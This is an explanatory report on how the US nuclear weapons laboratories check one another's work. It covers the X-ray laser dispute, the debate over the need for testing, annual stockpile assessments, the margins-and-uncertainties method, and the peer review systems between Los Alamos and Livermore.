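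Inspectors found two of the three faults, and a nuclear test revealed the third. Miller and colleagues do not mention Los Alamos playing a part in any of these discoveries. Los Alamos designers may have had private doubts about the safety mechanism, and a formal review in 1960 might have brought those doubts out. But a reviewer with only the drawings could have said at most that the device might corrode.

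The W47 also shows the risk of doing without tests. Its designers could not test the solution they wanted, so they relied on judgement and a familiar technology, and for some years the country unknowingly had an unreliable warhead on its missile submarines.

### The X-ray laser

Los Alamos challenged Livermore over Excalibur, a proposed bomb-powered X-ray laser that Livermore hoped would destroy missiles in space. Excalibur became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983 and that newspapers nicknamed Star Wars.

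In December 1983 Livermore ran a test that appeared to show the laser working. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three of the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the programme was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about a far brighter version, Super-Excalibur. He wrote that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit of these claims for a member of Congress, notes that Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theoretical concept and that no one had tested it in a nuclear explosion.

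The technical objection came from inside Livermore. Soon after the December test, George Maenchen, a scientist there, circulated a memo about the instrument that measured the beam's brightness. The instrument contained reflectors that lit up when the laser struck them, but heat from the bomb could also make them glow. Nobody had calibrated the reflectors separately, so nobody could tell how much of the light came from the laser.

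In August 1984, Los Alamos added a laser to one of its own nuclear tests, measured the output in a different way, and saw little or no sign of lasing. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos sent a caustic letter to George Miller, then a senior weapons manager at Livermore. Robinson doubted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser at all, and he warned that its managers were losing credibility by not standing up to Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood. After Livermore claimed another success in March 1985, Los Alamos physicists reviewed the results, ran the missing calibration in a test, and found that the reflectors did produce false signals.

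GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) gives a milder account. Its auditors interviewed the critics named in the press, and none of them disputed that lasing had occurred. Most supported the research while pointing out unsolved problems. GAO agreed that the power measurements had been inaccurate but rejected the term "design flaw", for reasons it said were classified. Los Alamos clearly helped to expose a bad measurement, but the National Academies' later statement that Los Alamos showed the whole concept to be infeasible goes further than GAO's account.

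Los Alamos was not uniformly sceptical of the X-ray laser. In May 1984 its staff helped Livermore and Sandia write a plan which indicated that the laser could reach the original brightness goal in the foreseeable future. Los Alamos also had its own interests in SDI. One of The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* describes its ten-year competition with Livermore to develop a different kind of laser for the programme, which Los Alamos and Boeing eventually won with a $500 million project. Officials in Washington therefore had a reason to discount what one competitor said about the other, although Los Alamos's criticism of the X-ray laser could still be right and the calibration test could be judged on its merits.

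#### Dissent at Livermore

Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought Teller was misleading the government. In December 1983 he drafted a letter to Keyworth saying that the laser was not ready for engineering, and in January 1985 he drafted one to Nitze calling Super-Excalibur's promised performance "not impossible, but very unlikely". Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send them, and Woodruff sent neither. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". He objected to the Nitze letter partly because it discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff did meet both men in person. He spent about two hours with Nitze but left him nothing in writing.

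Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. In a grievance letter to the University of California, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he said that staying would have lent his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He also accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and ordering that he receive no assignments that would make him visible. A university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". The Department of Energy asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate. They concluded that Teller and Wood had spoken as individuals, and Dacey thought Batzel was entitled to stop the letters. As former laboratory heads, both investigators were well qualified to understand the matter, but they were less suited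 to give an outsider's view of how a laboratory director had treated a critic.

GAO found that Woodruff and other Livermore managers had made claims similar to most of those he objected to, which weakened his case. About two weeks after drafting his letter to Keyworth, he told officials in a memo that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though he added that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. But GAO only compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official ones and did not determine whether either set was correct, so the audit would not have revealed it if the whole laboratory was too optimistic. Congressman Pete Stark later asked GAO to retract the audit as misleading. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that GAO refused, while admitting that some of the Livermore scientists it had questioned might since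 have changed their minds.

#### How long the claims lasted

Livermore corrected its test results in the summer of 1985, about eighteen months after Teller's letter to Keyworth and a year after the Los Alamos test. In April 1985, Wood had still used the uncorrected figures to brief the CIA director. GAO says that Livermore gave the SDI office revised data in July, although press reports at the time quoted officials who were furious that the briefing had left out the problem.

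The laser programme continued after the correction. Late in 1985, Representatives Edward Markey, Bill Green and 28 colleagues asked the Pentagon to postpone a $30 million test until Livermore had fixed its instruments (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*). The Pentagon replied that there was no reason to wait (Los Angeles Times, *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*). GAO agreed with the Pentagon because Livermore had already changed some of the equipment. In the 1986 budget year, the SDI office gave Livermore an extra $20 million for the laser, and the Department of Defense proposed transferring another $62 million, most of it to Livermore.

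In February 1986, fourteen months after Teller had described the desk-sized weapon to Nitze, Batzel told a House committee that no data supported it. By 1988 Super-Excalibur faced budget cuts, but Energy Secretary John Herrington was still unhappy that the argument had become public. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

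Los Alamos had done a rival's job by criticizing Livermore's work competently, from outside its chain of command and with its own measurement. This corrected the physics fairly quickly, but it did much less to correct what Teller had told policymakers, because he could reach them directly and Los Alamos had no formal role in reviewing his claims.

### Kidder and Miller on the need for tests

The two laboratories had less reason to disagree about whether the country needed nuclear tests, since both depended on them. The best-known challenge to the need for tests came from within Livermore. In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a veteran weapons physicist there, study whether past faults in warheads showed that testing was necessary, and whether inspection, non-nuclear experiments and rebuilding old warheads would be enough without it. Batzel agreed and gave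 Kidder access to the material, but he also had George Miller, Woodruff's successor, write a separate report.

Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, reviewed fourteen designs that supporters of testing often cited. He concluded that their problems had "little if any relevance" to the weapons of 1987. He judged the existing warheads reliable, and robust enough for factories to rebuild them without a nuclear test. He recommended a funded programme to prepare for a test ban.

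Miller and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. They argued that experts could be wrong about the current weapons, because experts had considered every one of the troubled weapons adequately tested when it entered service. They denied that any weapon could be "thoroughly tested", since most types had fewer than ten nuclear tests in their lifetime. They also doubted that anyone could copy an old warhead exactly, because suppliers go out of business, materials vary between batches, and factory workers know things that the specifications leave out. When Livermore rebuilt the W68 with a more stable explosive, a test gave a lower yield than the designers expected, and they never found out why.

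The two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Miller's group accepted that experienced designers could maintain the stockpile without tests for a while, perhaps only three to five years, and that larger, heavier warheads would depend less on testing. The W68's yield was disappointing but still acceptable, which supports Kidder's case, though the Navy had to follow a strict maintenance schedule.

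In 2002 the National Academies returned to the question of why some later tests gave surprising results. They found that nearly all the yearly "stockpile confidence" tests had used newly made warheads. When a result differed from expectations, the cause was a change in the final design or in manufacturing, "certainly not" ageing. That supports Kidder's view that existing weapons could last without tests. It also supports Miller's warning about rebuilding them, because small changes in manufacture had produced results the designers did not expect.

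Kidder fared much better than Woodruff. He published his disagreement as a Livermore report, alongside one from the laboratory's management. But Congress had invited him by name, and he was disputing a policy rather than accusing colleagues of misleading the President's advisers. Without that invitation, it is not clear that anyone at either laboratory would have set out the case against testing so fully.

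### Did rivalry reward overselling?

The X-ray laser supports a broader charge that the rivalry rewarded laboratories for promising new weapons rather than for correcting mistakes. Livermore had grown by offering what Los Alamos did not, and Teller used much the same methods with the Navy in 1956 as he later did with Reagan's advisers. Success also encouraged compact designs with smaller margins, which were harder to trust without more tests. Some critics even alleged that the laboratories had deliberately designed weapons that would need continued testing. A University of California advisory committee rejected this allegation in 1987 after meeting designers at both laboratories, though the university ran both at the time.

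Defenders of the system can reply that the military, not the laboratories, put small size and low weight above reliability. They can also cite Miller and colleagues, who say that modernisation had cut the number of US weapons by nearly 25 per cent and their total explosive power by 75 per cent, while making them safer. And if a laboratory oversold a warhead, it risked a failed test in Nevada that would be widely known among people with clearances. Teller's Polaris promise was bold, but Livermore built the warhead within the few years it had.

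The reply is fairly convincing for ordinary warheads but less so for the X-ray laser. A usable laser weapon was so far off that no single test could prove Teller wrong, and each disappointing result could be used to argue for another experiment. The reply also does not entirely clear the laboratories of responsibility for what the military wanted. The naval officers who heard Teller in 1956 had not known that such a small warhead was possible, and his offer helped create the demand for it.

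The rivalry's record in correcting errors is harder to defend. A laboratory gained work, staff and prestige by winning an assignment, but little by finding a fault in a warhead that its rival had already delivered. The National Academies' committee strongly endorsed design competition and, in its history of the Cold War, credited the rivalry with smaller warheads, safer explosives and better detonators. But its only example of one laboratory overturning the other's work is the X-ray laser, which never became a weapon.

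## How are weapons assessed each year without nuclear tests?

When the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories lost the method that had revealed most of the serious problems in their deployed warheads. Instead, each year technicians take warheads apart, scientists model the effects of what they find, and the laboratory directors report whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable. Each director must also say whether the country needs a nuclear test to settle any remaining doubt.

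### From the moratorium to the present law

Los Alamos carried out the last American nuclear test, Divider, in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Grant (2021), in *Bridging Divider*, numbers it the 1,054th, although published totals vary slightly. The United States then began a voluntary moratorium. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never approved the treaty and it has not come into force. A President who wanted an underground test would therefore not have to withdraw from a treaty in force first.

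GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit for a House subcommittee, explains that nuclear tests also trained new designers, and that confidence in a deployed weapon depended heavily on the judgement of designers with a record of successful tests. In 1993 the Department of Energy set up stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains warheads through inspection, experiments and simulation. The first purpose listed in *Stockpile stewardship program*, a section of the U.S. Code, is to preserve the country's skills in designing, making and certifying nuclear weapons.

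President Clinton required a yearly assessment of the weapons in 1995. Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, told Kimball and Giacomo of the Arms Control Association that the government created it as part of the decision to give up full-scale tests. Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2002, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003. According to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code, the provision later became section 2525 of title 50 and is now section 6117 of title 10. Public Law 119-60 moved it there in December 2025, changing its number and layout but not the directors' duties.

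### One year's cycle

The assessment starts with evidence from real warheads. Each year, engineers at the Pantex Plant in Texas examine at least one weapon of every type and run non-nuclear tests on it, according to Sandia Lab News. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told the Denver Gazette that his laboratory also pulls parts from the stockpile and takes them apart.

Inspecting a small sample works well for finding a fault that every warhead of a type shares, such as an unsuitable adhesive, but much less well for finding a rare one. In a hypothetical case where a fault affected one warhead in fifty, inspectors who opened ten would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

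When inspectors find something odd, the responsible laboratory can open what the law calls a significant finding investigation. The investigators try to establish the cause, how many warheads share the problem, and whether it matters, since a corroded part does not necessarily mean a failed weapon. Livermore could use a nuclear test to find out how much corrosion the Polaris warhead would tolerate, but investigators today must rely on calculations and smaller experiments.

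The nuclear explosive package is the hardest part to investigate. GAO explains that engineers cannot check it one component at a time, because its parts interact in complicated ways within a very short time.

Most of the old tests measured broad results such as yield, and only a few collected data on the uncertainties about a particular part of the package. NNSA has therefore spent heavily on other evidence, including about $7.6 billion on six scientific programmes between 2001 and 2005. Nearly half of that went to supercomputers and weapons simulations. More evidence comes from subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use plutonium but stop short of a chain reaction. NNSA does not always announce these experiments. In late 2025, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the last publicly known ones dated from May 2024, and that NNSA's acting head had not answered when asked whether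 one planned for April 2025 took place.

Each director then writes a report covering only the weapons for which that laboratory is directly responsible. Sandia's report covers every type because the laboratory is responsible for some part of each. A red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories challenges the conclusions before the director reports them. The head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, reports separately on whether the weapons can still do their military job and what could replace a deficient type.

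The deadlines below come from *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the current section of the U.S. Code.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command | Report to the Secretary of Energy or of Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments |
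| 1 February | The two Secretaries | Send every report to the President, with their own conclusions |
| 15 March | The President | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |
| 30 March | The directors and the commander | Brief the defence committees, if the President has not forwarded the reports |

The Secretaries' deadline used to be 1 March, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a study of how the two departments carried out the assessment. The current, earlier deadline gives the President six weeks with the reports instead of two.

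#### What a director must say about testing

A director's report must say whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem. If one is, the director must identify the test and explain why no alternative would resolve the problem. The director must also identify any test that is not necessary but "might have value", and say how ready the country is to carry it out. A director can therefore report that no test is needed and still describe what scientists would learn from one.

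The report must also state whether the laboratory's scientific tools are good enough to support its conclusions, and identify anything that makes an accurate judgement harder. Old equipment might be one such problem. NNSA told GAO, for an audit published in July 2026, that many of its scientific and engineering facilities were decades old.

#### Why the reports travel unchanged

The Secretaries must pass on each director's report "without change", though they can add comments and reach a different conclusion. If the President holds back the reports, the directors brief Congress themselves. Congress seems to have wanted to make it hard for anyone in Washington to suppress bad news about a warhead. An older provision of the U.S. Code also barred action against laboratory directors for giving their individual views.

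These rules protect directors much better than they protect people who disagree with a director. In the X-ray laser dispute, Livermore's own director preferred that Roy Woodruff's letters not go out. Today a red team sends its findings to the director, who puts a "concise summary" of them in the report, so the person being criticized decides how to describe the criticism. A director would probably hesitate to distort the findings, since experts at two other laboratories know what they wrote, but the law does not require that Congress receive the team's full text.

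The public cannot check any of this because the law requires the submissions to be classified.

### Assessing an old warhead and certifying a new one

The annual assessment is a check on whether warheads the military has already accepted still meet its requirements. Certification, in the stricter sense, happens before a new or altered warhead enters the stockpile, when the laboratories declare that the design meets those requirements. Officials and journalists often say that the government "certifies" the stockpile every year, and even Sandia's newspaper has called the yearly assessment an "annual stockpile assessment certification".

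Certifying a new design without a test is usually harder than assessing an old warhead. The old warhead is based on a design that worked in tests in Nevada, so assessors can concentrate on what has changed since. A new design may differ from the tested ones in many ways, so the laboratory has to rely on its models further beyond the test data.

A life extension programme replaces an old warhead's ageing parts so that it can serve for decades more, and the laboratories then have to certify the result. Exact copies may be impossible, as Miller and colleagues had argued against Kidder. GAO gave two further reasons in 2006: workers had made each weapon more or less by hand, and the factories had since dismantled some production lines. NNSA officials also worried that many small changes would gradually make the weapons' performance less certain. They hoped to avoid this with the Reliable Replacement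 Warhead, a redesign that would be easier to make and to certify without a test. Congress repealed the legal basis for the replacement programme in 2009.

The laboratories now have a great deal to certify, with seven warhead modernisation programmes under way at once, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2025 NNSA completed the first B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, almost a year early. Congress wants more projects to move quickly, and its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) created a programme for new or modified weapons that aims to produce the first unit within five years of starting a project. The programme is to reuse existing components as far as possible, which should keep designs closer to tested ones. It is also to use "tailored risk-acceptance processes", which might mean accepting weaker evidence in return for earlier delivery.

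### Margins and uncertainties

For the first decade without tests, the laboratories had no common way of deciding when they had enough evidence. An NNSA advisory committee complained in 2002 that the laboratories' certification process was ill defined and unevenly applied. By then Los Alamos and Livermore had begun developing a shared method, called the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The heads of their weapons programmes described it in a 2003 paper.

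Experts first draw up a "watch list" of the factors that matter most to whether the weapon works. GAO compares this to a petrol engine, in which the fuel must ignite in every cylinder, so a mechanic would want to know the state of the spark plugs and the mixture of fuel and air. For each item on the list, the experts decide what range of values would be acceptable and at what point the weapon would fail. They then calculate the margin, M, which is the distance between the value they expect and the point of failure, and the uncertainty, U, which is how far off that calculated margin could be. Dividing M by U gives a "confidence ratio".

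Suppose some quantity must reach at least 100 units for the next stage of the explosion to work. One laboratory's model predicts 130, with an uncertainty of 15, and the other's predicts 122, with an uncertainty of 20.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Point of failure | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted value | 130 | 122 |
| Margin (M) | 30 | 22 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 15 | 20 |
| Ratio (M/U) | 2.0 | 1.1 |

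Both models predict that the weapon will work, and their predictions differ by 8 units, which is less than either team's uncertainty. But the first team's pessimistic case is 115, well above the point of failure, while the second team's is only 102. A director who saw only the first calculation would have little reason to worry about this item.

The director should find out why the ratios differ before deciding which to believe. The second team's ratio would rise to about 1.5 if it adopted only the first team's prediction or only its uncertainty. So about half the disagreement is over what the weapon will do, and half is over how uncertain that prediction is. The second team may have allowed for the ageing of a material that the first team treated as new, or one model may match the old test records better.

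The director also has to choose a remedy. To bring the second team's ratio up to 2, scientists could run experiments that cut its uncertainty from 20 to 11, or engineers could change the weapon so that the predicted value rises from 122 to 140. The laboratories told GAO that they intended to use QMU to make such spending decisions.

#### What the ratio leaves out

The 2003 paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" for every critical item but did not define the word. Readers might therefore disagree about whether a margin 1.1 times the uncertainty is enough.

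The separate ratios are also hard to combine into an overall answer. In a 2004 review commissioned by NNSA, the agency's own Science Council reported that it had seen no method, "even in principle", for turning all the margins and uncertainties into one probability that the package would work. If a weapon has twenty items on its watch list, somebody still has to judge what the twenty ratios mean together.

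The larger weakness, I think most engineers would agree, is the watch list itself.

If the experts leave something off the list, nobody calculates a margin for it. Designers might not have foreseen the W80's failure in the cold even if they had carefully calculated M/U for the items they already had in mind.

### GAO's criticism in 2006

Los Alamos and Livermore had developed QMU together, but GAO found that they were applying it differently. Livermore started from "failure modes", believable ways the weapon could go wrong, such as through a redesigned part, a change in manufacturing or aging. It was using this approach on the W80, for which it had taken over responsibility from Los Alamos. Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and set "performance gates", the conditions the weapon must meet at each stage to reach its expected yield. It was using these on the W76.

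The laboratories also calculated and combined uncertainties differently, which can change the answer. Suppose the first team's uncertainty of 15 came from two sources, 9 units from a material and 12 from the computer model. If the two errors are independent, the usual rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 15. A more cautious team might add the errors directly and get 21. The ratio would then fall from 2 to 1.4, even though both teams agreed about the physics.

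JASON, a group of outside scientists, reviewed QMU in 2005 and found that laboratory staff disagreed about whether expert judgement, as well as calculation, was an integral part of it. JASON still called QMU highly promising and noted that the margin was large compared with the uncertainty for most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied.

GAO also criticised NNSA's management. One plan called for the laboratories to identify and reduce the main uncertainties by 2014, while a budget document said they would complete QMU by 2010. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 per cent complete at the end of the 2004 budget year, but its officials could not show how they measured this. GAO made five recommendations, aimed at getting the laboratories to agree on a technical approach and at improving how the work was managed.

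NNSA generally agreed with both aims but replied that the laboratories had already implemented QMU and that GAO had given them too little credit. GAO revised its report to acknowledge that the laboratories were using the method on real problems. The National Academies later examined QMU, including the differences among the laboratories, and in 2009 called it a valuable framework.

GAO expected the laboratories to keep some differences in method, but wanted people to understand those differences and reconcile them where necessary. That seems right. If one laboratory adds its uncertainties and the other takes the square root of the sum of their squares, a director comparing their ratios could mistake a difference in calculation for a physical one. But if both laboratories had to start from the same watch list, they would be more likely to overlook the same problem.

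### President Trump's call for tests

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant, and some listeners thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion.

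Energy Secretary Chris Wright said within days that the plan was for "systems tests" and "noncritical explosions", according to Defense Daily's *Trump*. Trump then told 60 Minutes that he wanted tests "to see how they work", and that Russia and China were testing in secret. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* says that neither the White House nor NNSA has since explained which kind of test he meant.

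#### The directors' answer

The directors give their formal answer in classified reports, so the public mostly hears it from others. In a letter to the administration, published by Senator Hirono's office as *Hirono, colleagues demand Trump administration reverse course on nuclear weapons testing*, a group of senators wrote that for decades, including under both Trump administrations, the directors had reported no need to resume explosive testing. The senators oppose testing, but officials with no obvious reason to help them have said much the same. Admiral Richard Correll told a Senate committee that he saw no need for warhead tests and supported the most recent assessment, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May 2026 Wright himself said there was "not a need for explosive testing", as Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026) reported.

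Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed the lab's 2025 letter on 22 September, about five weeks before the President's announcement. She told the lab's newspaper, "It's an honor to sign the letter," but the newspaper did not report her view on testing.

#### Need and benefit

Even without a technical need, a new test could still be useful. A former laboratory director quoted in NIPP (2025), the proceedings of a defence policy institute, accepted that the United States "could derive important benefits" from new tests but thought it would lose more than it gained. One reason, according to the experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts*, is that other countries would test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States already has the records of more than a thousand tests, so a rival with fewer would probably learn more from each new one.

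Even if the annual assessment shows that a test is unnecessary, a President might want one for reasons unrelated to whether the warheads work, such as answering a rival's tests. Wright and Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, both acknowledged in May that the President could decide to test without a technical need. Williams had said in January that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the President on the question, according to Salem (2026), in *NNSA’s Williams*.

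#### Preparations so far

NNSA has to stay ready to test if the President orders it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a full underground test, or six to ten months for a simple one, according to Exchange Monitor (2025). A simple test could show that a weapon explodes, but designers would probably learn less from it about why.

The administration's 2027 budget request has no separate line for nuclear weapons tests (Exchange Monitor, 2026). The request would raise spending on the research and engineering behind the assessments by 38 per cent, to about $4.6 billion, and spending on modernising production by 65 per cent, to about $8.8 billion.

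On 30 September 2026 NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, in an experiment to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to allegations that China is testing in secret. A "decoupled" explosion takes place in a large cavity, which muffles the shock that distant instruments would otherwise pick up. The experiment may help the government learn whether China is testing, but it provides no evidence about American warheads. The directors' next reports on those warheads were due on 1 December 2026, and the President should receive them by 1 February 2027.

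## How does one laboratory check the other's weapons?

Each year, experts from Los Alamos and Livermore review the other laboratory's warheads before its director reports on them. In the late 1990s, a second team repeated almost the entire evaluation of one warhead. Smaller reviews have since replaced that method. In some, the visiting experts only question the parent laboratory's work, and in others they make their own calculations.

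### Two full teams on one warhead

During the Cold War the laboratories compared notes after failed tests, but they did not routinely examine each other's deployed warheads. Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in October 1997, "You didn't look at the other guy's designs." After testing stopped, his office had pressed for a change because it wanted each design reviewed by people new to it, and wanted to make full use of the shrinking number of people who had conducted nuclear tests. His testimony is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998).

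The two departments responsible for nuclear weapons set up dual revalidation, in which two full teams evaluated the same warhead separately. They began with the W76, a Los Alamos design for the Trident submarine missile. Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site formed the original design team, and Livermore and Sandia's California site formed the independent review team. According to the National Academies, each team had to study the design, test history and inspection records in depth and judge whether the weapon still met its military requirements.

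Livermore ran its own tests and calculations as well as reading Los Alamos's papers. In *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Budget Request for FY 2002*, Livermore's director, Tarter (2001), told a Senate committee that his laboratory had run a new kind of experiment on the late stages of the W76 primary's compression, tested how the warhead's parts responded to stress and ageing, and recalculated the performance margins with its newest computer codes. Harold Smith, another Pentagon official, called the process "peer review such as the world has never seen".

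Sandia's two groups of systems engineers worked independently, but both relied mainly on component specialists from Albuquerque. If one of those specialists had misunderstood a part, the mistake could have affected both evaluations.

Victor Reis, who ran the Department of Energy's weapons programme, also wanted to use dual revalidation to train young scientists. They could ask the original designers the reasons for each decision, then see whether the new codes predicted the results of the old tests.

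The National Academies date the project to 1996 and 1997. Tarter described a four-year effort, and the California team submitted its final report in March 2000, so the earlier dates probably cover only part of the work. The laboratories used the results to plan the W76's life extension, but no other warhead went through the process. The National Academies say only that smaller, less formal reviews replaced it because people thought them "less cumbersome". The full process took too long to repeat for every weapon. The stockpile now has seven types, so a laboratory taking them one at a time, at four years each, would need 28 years, and the directors have to report on every type every year.

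A panel on the stockpile, appointed by Congress and chaired by former Livermore director John Foster, wanted to improve the method instead of dropping it. In its *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999), the panel asked for "a more efficient form of Dual Revalidation" and said the need was urgent because the experienced staff were growing old. About fifteen months later, in its *FY 2000 Report to Congress* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2001), it went further and proposed making each laboratory responsible for every weapon in the stockpile. The government did not adopt that idea, and each warhead still has one parent laboratory.

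### Livermore takes over the W80

A laboratory can also learn another's design by becoming responsible for it. In September 1998, Los Alamos started a project to refurbish the W80, a cruise missile warhead it had designed and that had once failed a nuclear test in the cold. Livermore and Sandia's California site reviewed whether the proposed changes were feasible, how the new parts would age and whether the factories could make them. The New Mexico and California teams also worked together on an up-to-date account of how the warhead performed.

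In January 2001, NNSA moved the W80 refurbishment to Livermore and made Los Alamos the reviewer. It did so to balance the two laboratories' workloads, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Refurbishment of the W80* (2003). Tarter added that the work would train Livermore's younger staff. Neither gave error correction as the purpose. Livermore was at first responsible only for the refurbished warheads, while Los Alamos kept responsibility for those already in service. Livermore took over responsibility for those as well in 2005, according to GAO.

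The W80 was the first weapon whose continuing evaluation went to a laboratory that had not designed it, Livermore. The transfer resembled both a peer review and a design competition, though the National Academies regard it as neither. Livermore had to go through the whole design before planning any changes. It also had more reason to be careful than a visiting reviewer, because it would have to certify the refurbished warhead and answer for any flaw it missed.

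That advantage probably fades once the new laboratory starts making its own decisions about a warhead, because it then has its own work to defend and needs an outside critic again. Los Alamos provided some of that criticism by reviewing Livermore's work several times. Livermore still assesses the W80-1, the version now in service, and leads the design of the nuclear package for its successor, the W80-4 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

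In July 2010, NNSA made Livermore the lead laboratory for extending the life of the W78, another Los Alamos design (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The Life of an Aging Weapon*, 2012). Los Alamos still assessed the existing W78 each year.

### Red teams and INWAP teams

Two kinds of team now do most of the yearly checks. Red teams criticise the parent laboratory's assessment, while teams in the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP) make their own. The table compares both with dual revalidation.

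| | Dual revalidation | Red team | INWAP team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two full teams, one from each design laboratory, with Sandia engineers | Experts from all three laboratories, some of them retired | Experts from the other design laboratory |
| Evidence | Design, test history and inspection records | Draft reports, briefings and interviews | Inspection and underground test data for all stockpile weapons |
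| Tools | Own codes and experiments | No experiments or data collection of their own | Own models and codes, with experiments where possible |
| Answers to | A joint military and Energy Department group | Director of the laboratory under review | Director of the laboratory under review |
| Basis | Agreement between the two departments | Required by law | Permitted by law |
| Frequency | Once, for the W76 | Every year | Every year |

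At Los Alamos, the director appoints the red team in February, and it delivers a written report in August. The team reads drafts of the laboratory's technical report on each warhead and interviews the managers and staff behind it (Shalles 2020, *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*). Laboratory officials told GAO for its 2007 study of the annual assessment that team members could question employees without telling management first. But the teams had no budget of their own, so they had to ask the people who held the data.

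A red team can find only some kinds of error. The technical reports it reviews summarise work done during the year and contain no new calculations. A good critic can notice that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, or that an assumption has no support. But finding a mistake in the code itself normally requires rerunning the problem, and the red team has to ask others to do that.

Los Alamos gave red team findings to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with staff. Wider sharing lets more designers learn from a criticism, though it might also make some red team members more careful about how they phrase it.

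INWAP was the laboratories' own idea. In 2006 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore began attending technical briefings on the warheads together, and two years later they and NNSA started INWAP. Congress then authorised such reviews in the defence act for fiscal year 2010, under the name "dual validation teams". Shalles says the laboratories later renamed these teams Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams.

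The U.S. Code requires each laboratory head to use a red team, but it only permits the NNSA administrator to set up dual validation teams. An administrator could therefore end dual validation, the more thorough check, without a change in the law. Dual validation teams must make independent calculations and pursue independent experiments. They can also see test data for every weapon in the stockpile, which is useful because an odd result in an old test of one warhead may help explain one from another. The red team must then review and challenge the work of both the dual validation team and the parent laboratory.

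### An INWAP review from start to finish

Suppose inspectors find that a material inside the W76 has shrunk slightly with age, and the director of Los Alamos asks Livermore whether the warhead will still reach its required yield. Livermore has a review team for each of the four Los Alamos weapon types (the B61, W76, W78 and W88), so its W76 team would handle the question.

The team first needs its own baseline, a computer model that can reproduce the weapon's nuclear and non-nuclear test history accurately enough. If the model matched most of the old tests but overestimated the yield of one by 10 per cent, the team could adjust a number to make it fit. That would be risky without knowing the cause, since the error might be in the model's physics, the recorded dimensions of the device, or the original measurement.

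When the baseline is good enough, the team puts the shrunken part into the model, predicts how the warhead will perform in the conditions the military has specified, and compares the result with the requirement. The team uses its own methods throughout and does not start from Los Alamos's answer.

In Shalles's account of the Los Alamos timetable, the team presents its preliminary results to the laboratory's technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, then briefs the director in August. Los Alamos's own designers respond, and the director considers both views before signing the annual letter by 30 September. In *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018), written while he was director of Los Alamos, Wallace describes hearing from the red team and Livermore's teams over the summer before signing. The written INWAP reports follow in December, so the director has to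 rely on the briefing.

The designers under review see the criticism about four months before their director does. This gives them time to correct a misunderstanding, such as one caused by an out-of-date drawing. The two teams can also settle a dispute between themselves, and the director may then never learn how much they disagreed. Livermore also receives a draft of Los Alamos's own report in late April, so from that point each side knows roughly what the other thinks.

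A finding does not require any particular response. The director can ask for more experiments, tell the designers to revise their work, or report less confidence in the warhead. The director's annual report has to summarise the results, so they are not entirely private, but the director cannot make the military act on them. The National Academies heard about some peer reviews in which the reviewers recommended a remedy and the Air Force or Navy did not adopt it, perhaps because of its cost.

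### Why the laboratories keep separate codes

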